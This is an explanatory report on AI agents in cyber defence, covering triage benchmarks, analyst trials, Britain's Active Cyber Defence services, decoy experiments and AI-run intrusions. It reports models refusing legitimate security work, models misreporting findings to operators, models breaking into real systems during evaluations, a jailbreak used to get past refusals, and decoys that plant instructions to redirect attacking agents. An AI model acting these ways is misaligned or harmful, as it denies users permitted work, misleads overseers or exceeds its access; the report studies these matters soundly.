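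This arrangement is reasonable for laptops. Losing access to a hospital's medication records for half an hour could do far more harm. Each mistake also lasts longer if the agent isolates so many machines that the reviews fall behind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* likewise limits unsupervised action to narrow, preapproved and reversible steps.

### Questions about simulated incidents

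Most benchmarks test the investigation but not the response. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Microsoft, staged eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and collected 57 tables of logs. For each question, the agent starts from one alert and must find a detail connected with another alert, such as the security identifier of an account the attacker used. It has to work out how the tables are organised and query them, often moving from one clue to the next.

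A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0.4 if it contains the last clue before the solution, 0.16 for the clue before that, and so on. On 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582 and the older GPT-4o averaged 0.293.

Wu and colleagues also changed which logs GPT-4o could search. It scored 0.26 with all the logs, 0.21 without the alert tables and 0.46 with only the alert tables. The last score is high because the researchers generated the questions from alerts, so the alert tables always contained the answers. A good score therefore shows that an agent can investigate an attack that other software has already detected. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can find an intruder who has set off no alerts or has switched off the logging.

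*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions instead. In one part, models read records of what malware did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files. In the other, they read published reports on attackers and their methods. A question can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and no others.

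On the 609 malware questions, models got 23% to 34% right, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. On the 588 questions about threat reports, they got 43% to 53%. The scoring may understate how useful the models are, because an analyst could still benefit from an answer that found three of four signs of ransomware. However, *OrgForge-IT* (2026) objects that multiple choice means the model does not have to find the evidence in raw logs. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that the format is an imperfect substitute for real work. They also did not test models on ranking threats within a particular business, partly because analysts may disagree about the correct order.

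In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested models on work closer to a full investigation. They took 25 incidents from security training sites and gave the models tools to examine network recordings, memory dumps and suspicious files. The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. Incidents had about nine questions on average, so even a model that answered 90% of questions correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get every question right in only about four incidents in ten.

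### Newer models and remembered answers

The strongest published results come from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026), which tested language-model agents on a public competition from the software company Splunk. Contestants investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The agents could search the logs and look up internet addresses. The researchers then asked the models the same questions without tools or logs.

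| Model | Score with tools | Score from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

The competition data has been public since 2017, so some models had probably learned the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 got half the points without seeing the logs. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 are better evidence of investigative skill, because both knew little beforehand and did very well with the logs. Even so, the agents had help on 23 of the 31 questions, for which they received the correct answers to earlier parts of the investigation.

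Small score differences between these models mean little. When Kassianik and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol under a different account status, its score fell to 78.8%, and they could not isolate the cause. A larger budget didn't reliably improve scores. Doubling it for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, raised the score from 73.0% to 73.9%. The full Claude Opus 4.8 run cost $28.80 for model use and paid lookups, excluding the log system and an analyst's time to review the answers.

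Some models also refuse security work because it resembles an attack. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts at these questions. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, to make GPT-5 complete their scenarios. A security team would want to know whether its model refuses such work before an incident occurs.

A fluent report can also hide a poor investigation. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tries to detect this with 794 cases based on 129 anonymised patterns of real incidents. Its scoring assumes that nothing happened unless the agent finds concrete evidence beyond the alert, so the agent earns no credit for repeating the alert more confidently.

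### Deciding which alerts to close

Every incident in the Splunk competition's fictional scenario was an attack, whereas most alerts in a working security operations centre are not. Models perform worse in tests that include harmless activity, but their errors depend heavily on how they receive the evidence.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models system logs in blocks and asked whether each block contained an attack. On recordings from a DARPA exercise, all five models detected all five attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless blocks (80%), while GPT-5 flagged 12 (8%). The harmless recordings included false positives from the provenance detector Velox, so Gemini would have been little use for filtering them out. All five models usually explained real attacks accurately.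 The models' false positives often came from unusual file names or bursts of activity.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite fault. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through Wazuh, the monitoring software from the Swedish trial. Five agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to find the rest of the evidence itself. The best design wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70%.

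The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may mean only that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. One design closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30% when at least one search found any. Across the five designs, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so these decisions were no better than closing alerts at random.

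Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate overall. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A third decides between them or orders more searches, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3%) and escalated about a dozen harmless ones.

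This is a very large improvement, but the test was narrower than it looks from the number of alerts. AIDA's designers had studied failures on the alerts they used to test it. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false positives. Nobody would have known to use that filter beforehand, and on a busier website the same rules would also fire on harmless errors. Still, AIDA's result doesn't show that it could recognise a quieter attack.

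Real attacks also account for far fewer than 18% of alerts. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 come from attacks. At the error rates in the test, AIDA would escalate nearly all of the 10, along with about 117 harmless alerts. Only 8% of the escalated alerts would come from attacks, but analysts would have about 127 alerts to read instead of 10,000.

### Trials with people

A benchmark can't show whether an assistant makes people better at their jobs. Most trials that try to measure this come from Microsoft, which sells the assistant Security Copilot. In January 2024, Edelman, Bono and colleagues at Microsoft reported that experienced analysts with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than a randomly chosen group without it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) recruited freelancers through the job site Upwork and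 gave half of them the assistant. The freelancers with it took about 30% less time and were about 35% more accurate at tasks such as troubleshooting failed logins. The other half could use any other tool, including rival AI, which made the comparison harder for Microsoft's product. But the tasks were set exercises in IT administration rather than responses to live intrusions.

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used data from live operations to compare organisations that adopted the assistant with others that did not. They subtracted one group's change from the other's. If the average time to resolve an incident fell from 10 hours to 6 among adopters and from 10 to 9 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the assistant would be a reduction of 3 hours. They found a reduction of about 30% in resolution time. They acknowledge that this does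 not establish cause, since organisations chose whether to adopt the assistant. A company buying an AI assistant may also be hiring analysts and replacing old tools. Faster resolution could also mean that analysts were closing incidents too early.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) also used random assignment, but tested a more independent tool. The tool, a Microsoft agent, examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious, ranks them by priority and explains its verdict on each. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

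The first figure partly reflects the order of the emails. If the agent puts the malicious ones at the top, an analyst will find more of them in the first hour without reading any faster. This helps when there are more emails than anyone can read, but it helps less if the analyst eventually has to read them all. If the accuracy figure is a relative increase, the control group, which worked without the agent, was right at most 56% of the time, since 1.77 times anything higher would exceed 100%. Analysts who already do better than that have less to gain.

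There is less evidence from outside Microsoft. Deason and colleagues describe a 2024 thesis by Openime Oniagbi that tested language-model agents on tier-1 work in an artificial laboratory. The agents sped up triage and reduced analysts' mental effort, but worked better as assistants than on their own.

### False alarms and misplaced trust

Analysts have complained about false alarms for decades, but they don't all use the term in the same way. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms the practitioners described were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The accountant's script would be one if the IT department had installed it. A more accurate detector would not remove this alert, because the script did run and was disguised. The analyst,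 or any agent that takes over the triage, needs information about what the IT department did.

Analysts can learn to stop checking an agent that is nearly always right, much as people learn to ignore warnings after constant false alarms. Suppose an analyst has to approve 100 verdicts a day, three of which are wrong. Reading a verdict takes one minute, and repeating the searches behind it takes ten. Reading all 100 takes under two hours, but checking them properly would take almost 17. The analyst therefore has to accept most of them on trust, so the approval step offers much less protection than it appears to.

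Analysts in Bono's trial did not automatically approve the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. This is mildly reassuring, but approving a wrong "malicious" verdict usually means only that someone misses a harmless email. The finding does not cover wrong "harmless" verdicts, which can let an attacker in if analysts approve them.

The best evidence on over-reliance comes from outside security operations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security scenario. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts may behave differently, but a junior analyst with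 a few weeks' experience of a new agent might well resemble the people with a little knowledge.

Explanations may help people notice errors or only make the verdict more persuasive. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 analysts and 12 students each triaged 16 alerts with four styles of explanation. The experiment measured trust separately from accuracy, which is essential because an explanation that increases trust in wrong verdicts does harm.

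A centre can also test its own agent by checking some of the alerts it closes, but a small random sample finds few missed attacks. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, including the 7 attacks it missed. A 5% sample would contain 51 alerts and have about a 30% chance of including any of those attacks. Analysts would probably do better to start with alerts the agent closed after its searches found nothing. They could also plant a few known attacks among the day's alerts and see whether the agent, or the person approving its verdicts, catches them.

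## Blocking, takedown and deception in use

Most of the Active Cyber Defence in daily use requires far less judgement than sorting alerts. Britain's services mainly repeat a simple action, such as blocking an address or asking a company to remove a page, millions of times a year. Levy said they were meant to spare most British people most of the harm from common attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes yearly figures that form a long record of what the services did, but it is much harder to tell from them how many attacks the services prevented.

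### Removing malicious sites

Netcraft, the contractor behind the takedown service, looks for harmful servers as well as phishing sites and sends the removal requests. Government departments don't have to sign up.

The centre's report on 2022 counts takedowns in two ways, because one campaign may use many web addresses:

| Year | Campaigns | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 700,595 | 1,448,214 |
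| 2021 | 2.7 million | 3.1 million |
| 2022 | 1.8 million | 2.4 million |

HSToday, a security news site, reports that 1.2 million phishing campaigns were removed in the year covered by the centre's 2025 review, half of them within an hour. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) also gives 1.2 million for the past year, but calls them takedowns and applies the one-hour figure only to phishing addresses. The difference in wording matters because in 2022 about three-quarters of the campaigns involved mail servers sending extortion emails, and only 3% were ordinary phishing sites.

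The totals also depend on what the service looks for. In August 2022 it began using honeypots to find machines that were guessing passwords, which added 40,890 takedowns by December, although such attacks were already happening before then. Takedowns of cryptocurrency investment scams fell by three-quarters in 2022. The centre suggests that attackers gave up on these scams because the pages typically lasted only an hour. If so, fewer takedowns can be a sign of success, and the total is a poor measure of how well the service works.

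Public reports add less than one might expect from their number, because Netcraft has usually found the malicious sites already. In 2022, people forwarded 7.1 million suspicious emails and links, a third more than the year before, and these reports led to the removal of about 72,000 addresses.

How long a site stays up is more informative. Among phishing sites hosted in Britain, the median time online fell from 10 hours in 2021 to 7 in 2022, and for fake shops it fell from 46 days to 17. But the benefit of faster removal depends on when victims arrive. Suppose a phishing page would trick 100 people over a day. If they arrive evenly, removing the page after an hour saves about 96 of them. If 60 arrive in the first hour because the scammer sent all the emails at once, the same removal saves 40.

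The programme's best-known result is the fall in the share of the world's phishing sites hosted in Britain. ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK* reports that the share fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017. By December 2022 it was 1.7%, and Netcraft now puts it at 1% to 2%. Netcraft, which is paid to do the work, says its takedowns contributed to the fall, but the centre said it could not directly attribute the trend to them. The share can also fall because phishing grows faster elsewhere. And a criminal who moves a fake British tax page to a foreign host can still steal from British taxpayers, so the figure mainly shows that Britain became a less attractive place to host such pages.

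### Filtering domain names

Protective DNS tries to stop people from reaching harmful sites that are still online. When a council employee clicks a link, the service checks the site's name against its lists and withholds the site's address if it is listed as harmful. The same check can cut off malware that looks up its command-and-control server by name, but the malware stays on the computer, and security staff still have to find the infected machine. Help with finding it was among the improvements users requested most often.

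In 2022 the service protected more than 1,200 organisations. It handled 810 billion queries and blocked 11 billion of them, or about 1.4%. A single attack can account for many blocked queries. Malware on one infected computer that tries to reach its server once a minute produces 1,440 a day. The centre acknowledged that an increase in blocking could mean more attacks, better detection or both.

Most of this filtering checks domain names against lists, but some of the lists come from software that looks for patterns. Nominet, the company that runs the service for the centre, groups domains that share infrastructure and searches new names for misspelled brands. It combines the results with registration records and page content and presents likely phishing sites to analysts. The confirmed sites then serve as training data for machine-learning models that detect more.

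The list produced by this research blocked over 20,000 domains in November and December 2022 that no other supplier had found. Users had tried to reach them about 35,000 times, roughly one in 50,000 of the queries the service would block in two months at its average rate. The list still matters, because a single visit to an unknown phishing site can give an attacker a password, while much of the larger total may be malware repeating the same queries. But the headline figure is almost entirely evidence for ordinary blocklists rather than machine learning.

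### Stopping forged email

Protection against forged email uses no machine learning. An organisation publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email and adds a digital signature to each message. It also publishes a DMARC policy, which sets out how receiving systems should handle messages that fail these checks. Under a strict policy, they should reject or quarantine such messages. The centre's Mail Check service helped organisations set this up and showed them how often criminals were forging their addresses.

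The figures below cover 30 days around the end of 2022. The last column is the number of forged emails sent minus the number DMARC blocked, though spam filters may have caught some of those it didn't block.

| Sector | Forged emails | Blocked by DMARC | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial departments | 83,373,427 | 99.6% | 352,499 |
| Universities, colleges and schools | 4,112,819 | 50% | 2,073,434 |
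| Local government | 538,435 | 87% | 71,968 |
| Health | 428,047 | 25% | 322,747 |
| Agencies and public bodies | 154,810 | 43% | 88,447 |

Criminals forged ministerial addresses twenty times as often as those of universities, colleges and schools, but nearly six times as many forgeries of education addresses got past the check. Every central government department had a strict policy by then, compared with 29% of universities. This is fairly direct evidence of prevention, because a rejected message never reaches anyone. It does not show how much fraud stopped, since criminals can register similar-looking addresses that the policy does not cover.

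Mail Check's own contribution is less certain. Of the schools using it, 41% had a strict policy, compared with 9% in a sample of 1,000 English schools. Schools that sign up for a security service probably take more interest in security to begin with, so some of them would have adopted the policy anyway.

### Warning the owners

The Early Warning service tells organisations about signs of attack on their networks. An organisation registers its internet addresses and receives an alert when one appears in the centre's information about malicious activity. HSToday reports 13,178 organisations enrolled and 316,343 alerts sent, an average of 24 per organisation. A newer service run by Netcraft also looks for vulnerable systems across the British internet and contacts owners who never enrolled.

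A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and the Web Check website scanner recorded whether owners did. It raised about 12,600 urgent findings in 2022, and the number that owners resolved was equal to 95% of that total. Some of the findings were expiring website certificates, which the owners might have renewed without a reminder.

Australia publishes figures that come closer to measuring outcomes. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reports that the Australian Signals Directorate sent more than 4,400 notifications in the year to June 2026, which helped victims identify over 360 incidents. One alert about flaws in web-hosting software went to 340 organisations and helped confirm more than 60 incidents. Without it, the affected organisations might not have found the intruders for weeks. The figures don't show how much damage the intruders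 had already done.

### The second version, and private firms

In August 2024 the centre announced a second version of the programme. Whitehouse and Ellison, in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, explained that most of the services dated from 2017 and that the threat and the commercial market had since changed. The centre would now provide a service only where the market could not, and would aim to hand most of its successful new services to another part of government or a private company within three years. It began with Web Check, Mail Check and Early Warning, and invited security companies to run experiments alongside it. It was also considering whether to extend the programme beyond the public sector.

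Stevens and colleagues studied that question at King's College London in 2018. They found no significant technical obstacle to extending the services to private firms and broadly supported doing so. The difficulty was persuading firms to take part, because the centre has no legal power to require it and does not want one. Stevens and colleagues hoped that customers would come to prefer companies that offered this protection. They also warned that the programme could expand beyond its original purpose, and that it would need a high standard of openness because the centre belongs to an intelligence agency.

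Relying on customers' preferences is the weakest part of this plan. Customers can't see the scam pages their internet provider blocked, so they have little basis for choosing between providers. Stevens and colleagues also suggest that the programme might be a public good, which is something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. This fits some services better than others. Removing a phishing site fits, and it already benefits private firms because many scams imitate companies such as BT and Santander. DMARC fits less well because each firm still has to change its own settings.

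Domain filtering has since moved much closer to what Stevens and colleagues proposed. In May 2024 the centre introduced Share and Defend, which passes lists of harmful sites to internet providers, who block them for their customers. According to Computer Weekly, the service has blocked almost a billion early-stage attacks and attempts to visit dangerous sites. The service shows that a government list can work on private networks without a law forcing providers to use it. Sharing lists this widely also makes mistakes more serious, because one wrong entry could cut off a harmless business from millions of households.

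Small firms are a harder case for the new policy. When the centre researched a simple vulnerability checker, it found that these firms had little confidence in commercial products and that the bulk scanning data behind such a tool cost around £100,000. The centre can buy that data once and share the results with everyone, but a private company taking over the service would need paying customers, and the firms most in need of help may not be willing to pay.

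None of these measures was meant to stop the most capable attackers, and serious attacks have continued to increase. RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, pointed out that "highly significant" incidents rose by 50% in the year covered by the 2025 review. The number of blocked queries, though in the billions, doesn't indicate whether a hospital or a car factory is safe from a determined intruder, but the rise in incidents doesn't prove that the services fail at their own task. The centre's newer Cyber Shield programme aims to use AI agents for detection, analysis and response (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026).

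### Removing malware from victims' computers

Blocking a criminal's server leaves the malware on the victims' machines. So in the Coreflood case of 2011, the servers that replaced the criminals' had to resend the stop command every time an infected machine rebooted. Police have since deleted malware from computers without the owners' consent.

Emotet spread mainly by email and gave other criminals a way into the computers it infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021, over 45,000 of them in the United States. In January 2021 police in several countries took control of its servers. Infected computers regularly fetched updates from these servers, so the police replaced the update with a file of their own. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. It did not remove other malware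 that Emotet had installed, so a computer could still be infected. The criminals began rebuilding the network in November 2021, using machines infected by another botnet.

The legal authority for the Emotet operation came mainly from the countries where the servers were, although the file reached computers in many others. American courts have dealt with this question of authority more directly. Since 2016, federal rules have let a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers when they are spread across five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. The FBI told many owners only afterwards. It did not repair the flaw that had let the attackers in or look for anything else they had left behind.

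A smaller operation targeted PlugX, malware that a Chinese state-backed group had used for years. One version kept spreading through USB drives even after its operators had apparently abandoned it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address that this version contacted, and found tens of thousands of infected machines connecting to it every day. The malware contained a command to delete itself. French police began using the command in July 2024, and the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania to do the same in the United States. By January 2025 the command had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers.

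The FBI tested the command first and reported that it did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. Testing was essential because a faulty command could have damaged thousands of machines at once. The clean-up could not reach computers that were switched off, and an infected USB drive could bring the malware back. All these operations used a fixed command that people had checked beforehand. They are therefore good evidence that well-prepared defenders can safely change strangers' computers, but weak evidence for letting software choose such actions by itself.

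### Why decoys raise few false alerts

Decoys tend to raise fewer false alarms than other detectors because they have no legitimate users. A detector on a real file server has to distinguish a thief from the staff who open files there, while anyone who connects to a decoy file server has either made a mistake or is looking around. A honeytoken is decoy data that works the same way. For example, a defender might leave a fake administrator password in a text file and raise an alert whenever someone tries to log in with it.

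Decoys still receive some harmless connections, because staff mistype addresses and maintenance software scans whole networks. Suppose a decoy receives one harmless connection each month and one from an intruder each year. Only one in 13 of its alerts is true, but the security team has to check just 13 alerts a year, whereas the detector in the earlier base-rate example produced about 1,000 false alerts a day.

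A decoy detects only intruders who touch it, so the number of decoys matters. If an intruder tries five machines at random on a network where half are decoys, the chance of missing every decoy is about 3%. If only 5% are decoys, the chance rises to about 77%. An intruder who scans the whole network will touch a decoy in either case, while one who already knows which server to attack may never touch one.

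In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) argues that simple decoys suit most organisations better than elaborate honeypots. A realistic honeypot where defenders can study an intruder takes a lot of work to build and keep safe, while a decoy that only answers a scan takes little work and still gives early warning.

### The Tularosa experiments

The best evidence on how decoys affect skilled attackers comes from the Tularosa Study, an experiment with professional red teamers, people whose job is to test security by attacking it. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 of the 139 participants. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. They had to gather as much information as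 they could and find ways to break in, without jeopardising later operations.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups:

| Group | Participants | Decoys on the network | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 35 | None | No |
| Warned only | 28 | None | Yes |
| Decoys only | 30 | 50 | No |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 50 | Yes |

The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. These failures alone did not reveal the decoys, because attacks on real machines also fail for many reasons.

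Every participant who faced the decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine, so a defender who acted on the first alert would have had a chance to stop each of them. The Snort intrusion detection system also raised 42% more alerts per person when decoys were present, while its alerts on real machines fell by 44%.

Decoys also reduced the attackers' progress. Successful uses of EternalBlue, the break-in method participants used most, fell by 65%, and failed attempts doubled. Decoys made up half of the machines and received 52% of the commands that named a target, so they seem to have worked mainly by giving attackers twice as many places to look, rather than by being especially tempting.

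It is hard to say how much of the delay came from deception, because the groups with decoys had 100 machines to examine and the others had 50. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues chose this design because organisations add decoys to a network rather than replace real machines with them. Another group with 100 real machines would have shown how much time people lose on a larger network without deception.

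The related Moonraker Study tested deception on individual computers. Fewer participants completed the task when deception was present, and those who did took significantly longer. They spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

Neither result shows how long a decoy would delay a patient spy. More than half of the Tularosa participants normally had at least several days for a job, so the one-day limit probably made them hurry. No defenders were watching, and participants were not penalised for activity that could expose them. An intruder with months to work might scan much less and touch fewer decoys. But a real security team would have responded to the alerts, which the experiment did not allow.

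### When attackers expect decoys

The Tularosa results suggest that decoys don't have to be secret to work. Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned about them attacked twice as many, on average, as those who had not. The warned group also made 45% more mistakes about which machines were real and what system each one ran, and 25% of them tried to use stolen passwords, compared with 53% of the control group. The warning gave them reason to be suspicious but did not help them decide what to suspect.

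A smaller pilot study shows how the effect changes with what attackers know. The same three-person team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

The first time, the team did not know about the decoys. It aimed 83% of its attacks at them, though they made up 19% of the machines, and blamed the failures on typing errors or its tools. Before the second attempt, the researchers told the team that decoys had fooled it. The team became more cautious and avoided Windows XP machines, including real ones, but still could not tell which machines were decoys. The third time, the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a long time looking for them, confidently identified real machines as fakes and never realised that there were no decoys.

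Only detailed knowledge helped the team. Before the last attempt, they read the decoy system's user guide and marketing material, which taught them what would set off an alert. They avoided detection, but had to stop sending traffic onto the network and use older, slower methods instead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the team had only three people, who learned from one attempt to the next. It does fit the larger experiment, however. A defender can gain from letting attackers know that decoys exist, but may lose the alerts if attackers learn how the decoys work.

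An attacker can buy a commercial decoy product and study it, as Skylight's researchers studied Cylance's antivirus software. Defenders can make what the attacker learns less useful by changing the decoys' settings and where they plant them.

### Britain's deception trials

The second version of the British programme is testing whether decoys work at a national scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports a pilot with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC wants to place at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud systems, along with two million honeytokens.

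The findings so far mostly concern the difficulties of using decoys. Suppliers describe the same things in different terms, and organisations lack impartial advice. A badly configured decoy may miss intruders while making its owner feel safe, or may give an attacker a way in. The centre also found that useful measures of results are hard to produce, so the planned numbers of decoys indicate the scale of the effort but not yet its benefit.

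About 90% of the organisations preferred not to reveal that they use deception. The centre noted evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has honeypots, which agrees with the Tularosa results. The organisations' caution is still understandable, because an announcement might deter a casual attacker but prompt a determined one to find out which product the organisation bought.

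### Decoys for AI attackers

Decoys can also reveal whether an attacker is a language-model agent. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research set up servers that looked easy to break into and hid instructions in the text the servers displayed, which a language model may follow but an ordinary attack script ignores. They also timed the replies, because a model usually answers faster than a person can read and type. In about three months they recorded more than eight million attack attempts and found only eight possible AI agents. That count is too old to show how common such attackers are now, and the method misses any agent that ignores the hidden instructions.

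Other decoys are designed to stop the agent or waste its time. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a system that runs fake services with obvious weaknesses. An agent that breaks into one reads text that redirects it. One version sends the agent through an endless series of folders, using up its owner's time and money. Another is meant to make the agent run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine, which raises the same legal problems as hacking back. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time against agents that used leading models of 2024.

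These decoys exploit the same weakness that lets attackers mislead a defender's language model. In the earlier tests, adaptive attackers got planted text past nearly every defence, so a defender who keeps revising a decoy's text may have the advantage. But newer models resist some kinds of planted instructions better, and the attacker can also change the agent. The success of a fixed text against agents in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of how well it would work against today's.

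The delay decoys cause may also matter less. The Tularosa participants each had one day and could work on only a few machines at a time. An attacker with many agents can examine 50 decoys at once and lose little beyond the cost of running the agents. A cautious agent may still slow down if it suspects decoys, as the red team did when it searched for decoys that weren't there.

A decoy's alerts should remain more reliable than its planted text, because a decoy with no legitimate users raises an alert when anything connects to it, whether or not the visitor reads or believes the text. Fast agents that try many machines will set off more of these alerts, but they leave defenders less time to act on the first one.

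## Incident reports and the dispute over machine-speed defence

An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the intruder moves on. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of how long defenders have to respond, because the intruders in them are real and choose their own methods. But few organisations publish details of their own breaches, and many of the figures come from companies that sell defences. The British government has concluded that AI agents must take over much of the response, while some experienced defenders think this would address the wrong problem.

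### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike, an American security company, publishes the most widely quoted measure of speed, the average breakout time for intrusions by criminals. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, uses it to argue against AI defenders in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay he published on his own website in September 2026. CrowdStrike's yearly averages are:

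| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

Hutchins points out that the times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI caused the later falls. This is fair, although only two of the five averages come from before 2023 and the largest percentage fall came in 2025. The decline has been fairly steady in absolute terms, at 14 to 22 minutes a year. The averages can't show how much of the decline is due to AI and how much to better ordinary tools or more experienced criminals.

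An average can also make the defenders' task look easier than it is. Suppose five intruders break out after 1, 5, 10, 30 and 99 minutes. The average is 29 minutes, but a team that always takes 29 minutes to contain an intruder stops only two of the five. On the other hand, the average leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, because those intruders never broke out.

### Intrusions run by AI

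In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators told the model it was doing a legitimate test for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to use stolen passwords. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

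Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and outside researchers complained that it published no technical traces they could use to check its account. If the account is right, even these attackers did not trust the agent with the most important steps.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had accidentally got into real-world systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

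Criminals and state-backed groups, meanwhile, had begun using a free tool called ARTEX. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the FBI's 13 November alert about the tool. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into commands that specialised agents carry out. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user must connect one. Attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no sign of refusing when the user described the work as penetration testing.

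The FBI linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected customer accounts. The FBI reported that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That period includes finding a way in, so it isn't directly comparable with CrowdStrike's breakout time of 29 minutes, which is measured from when the intruder is already inside.

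The developer had released ARTEX for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October. Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the withdrawal came too late because modified copies and a commercial version remained available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, but the count would not include panels that attackers kept on private networks.

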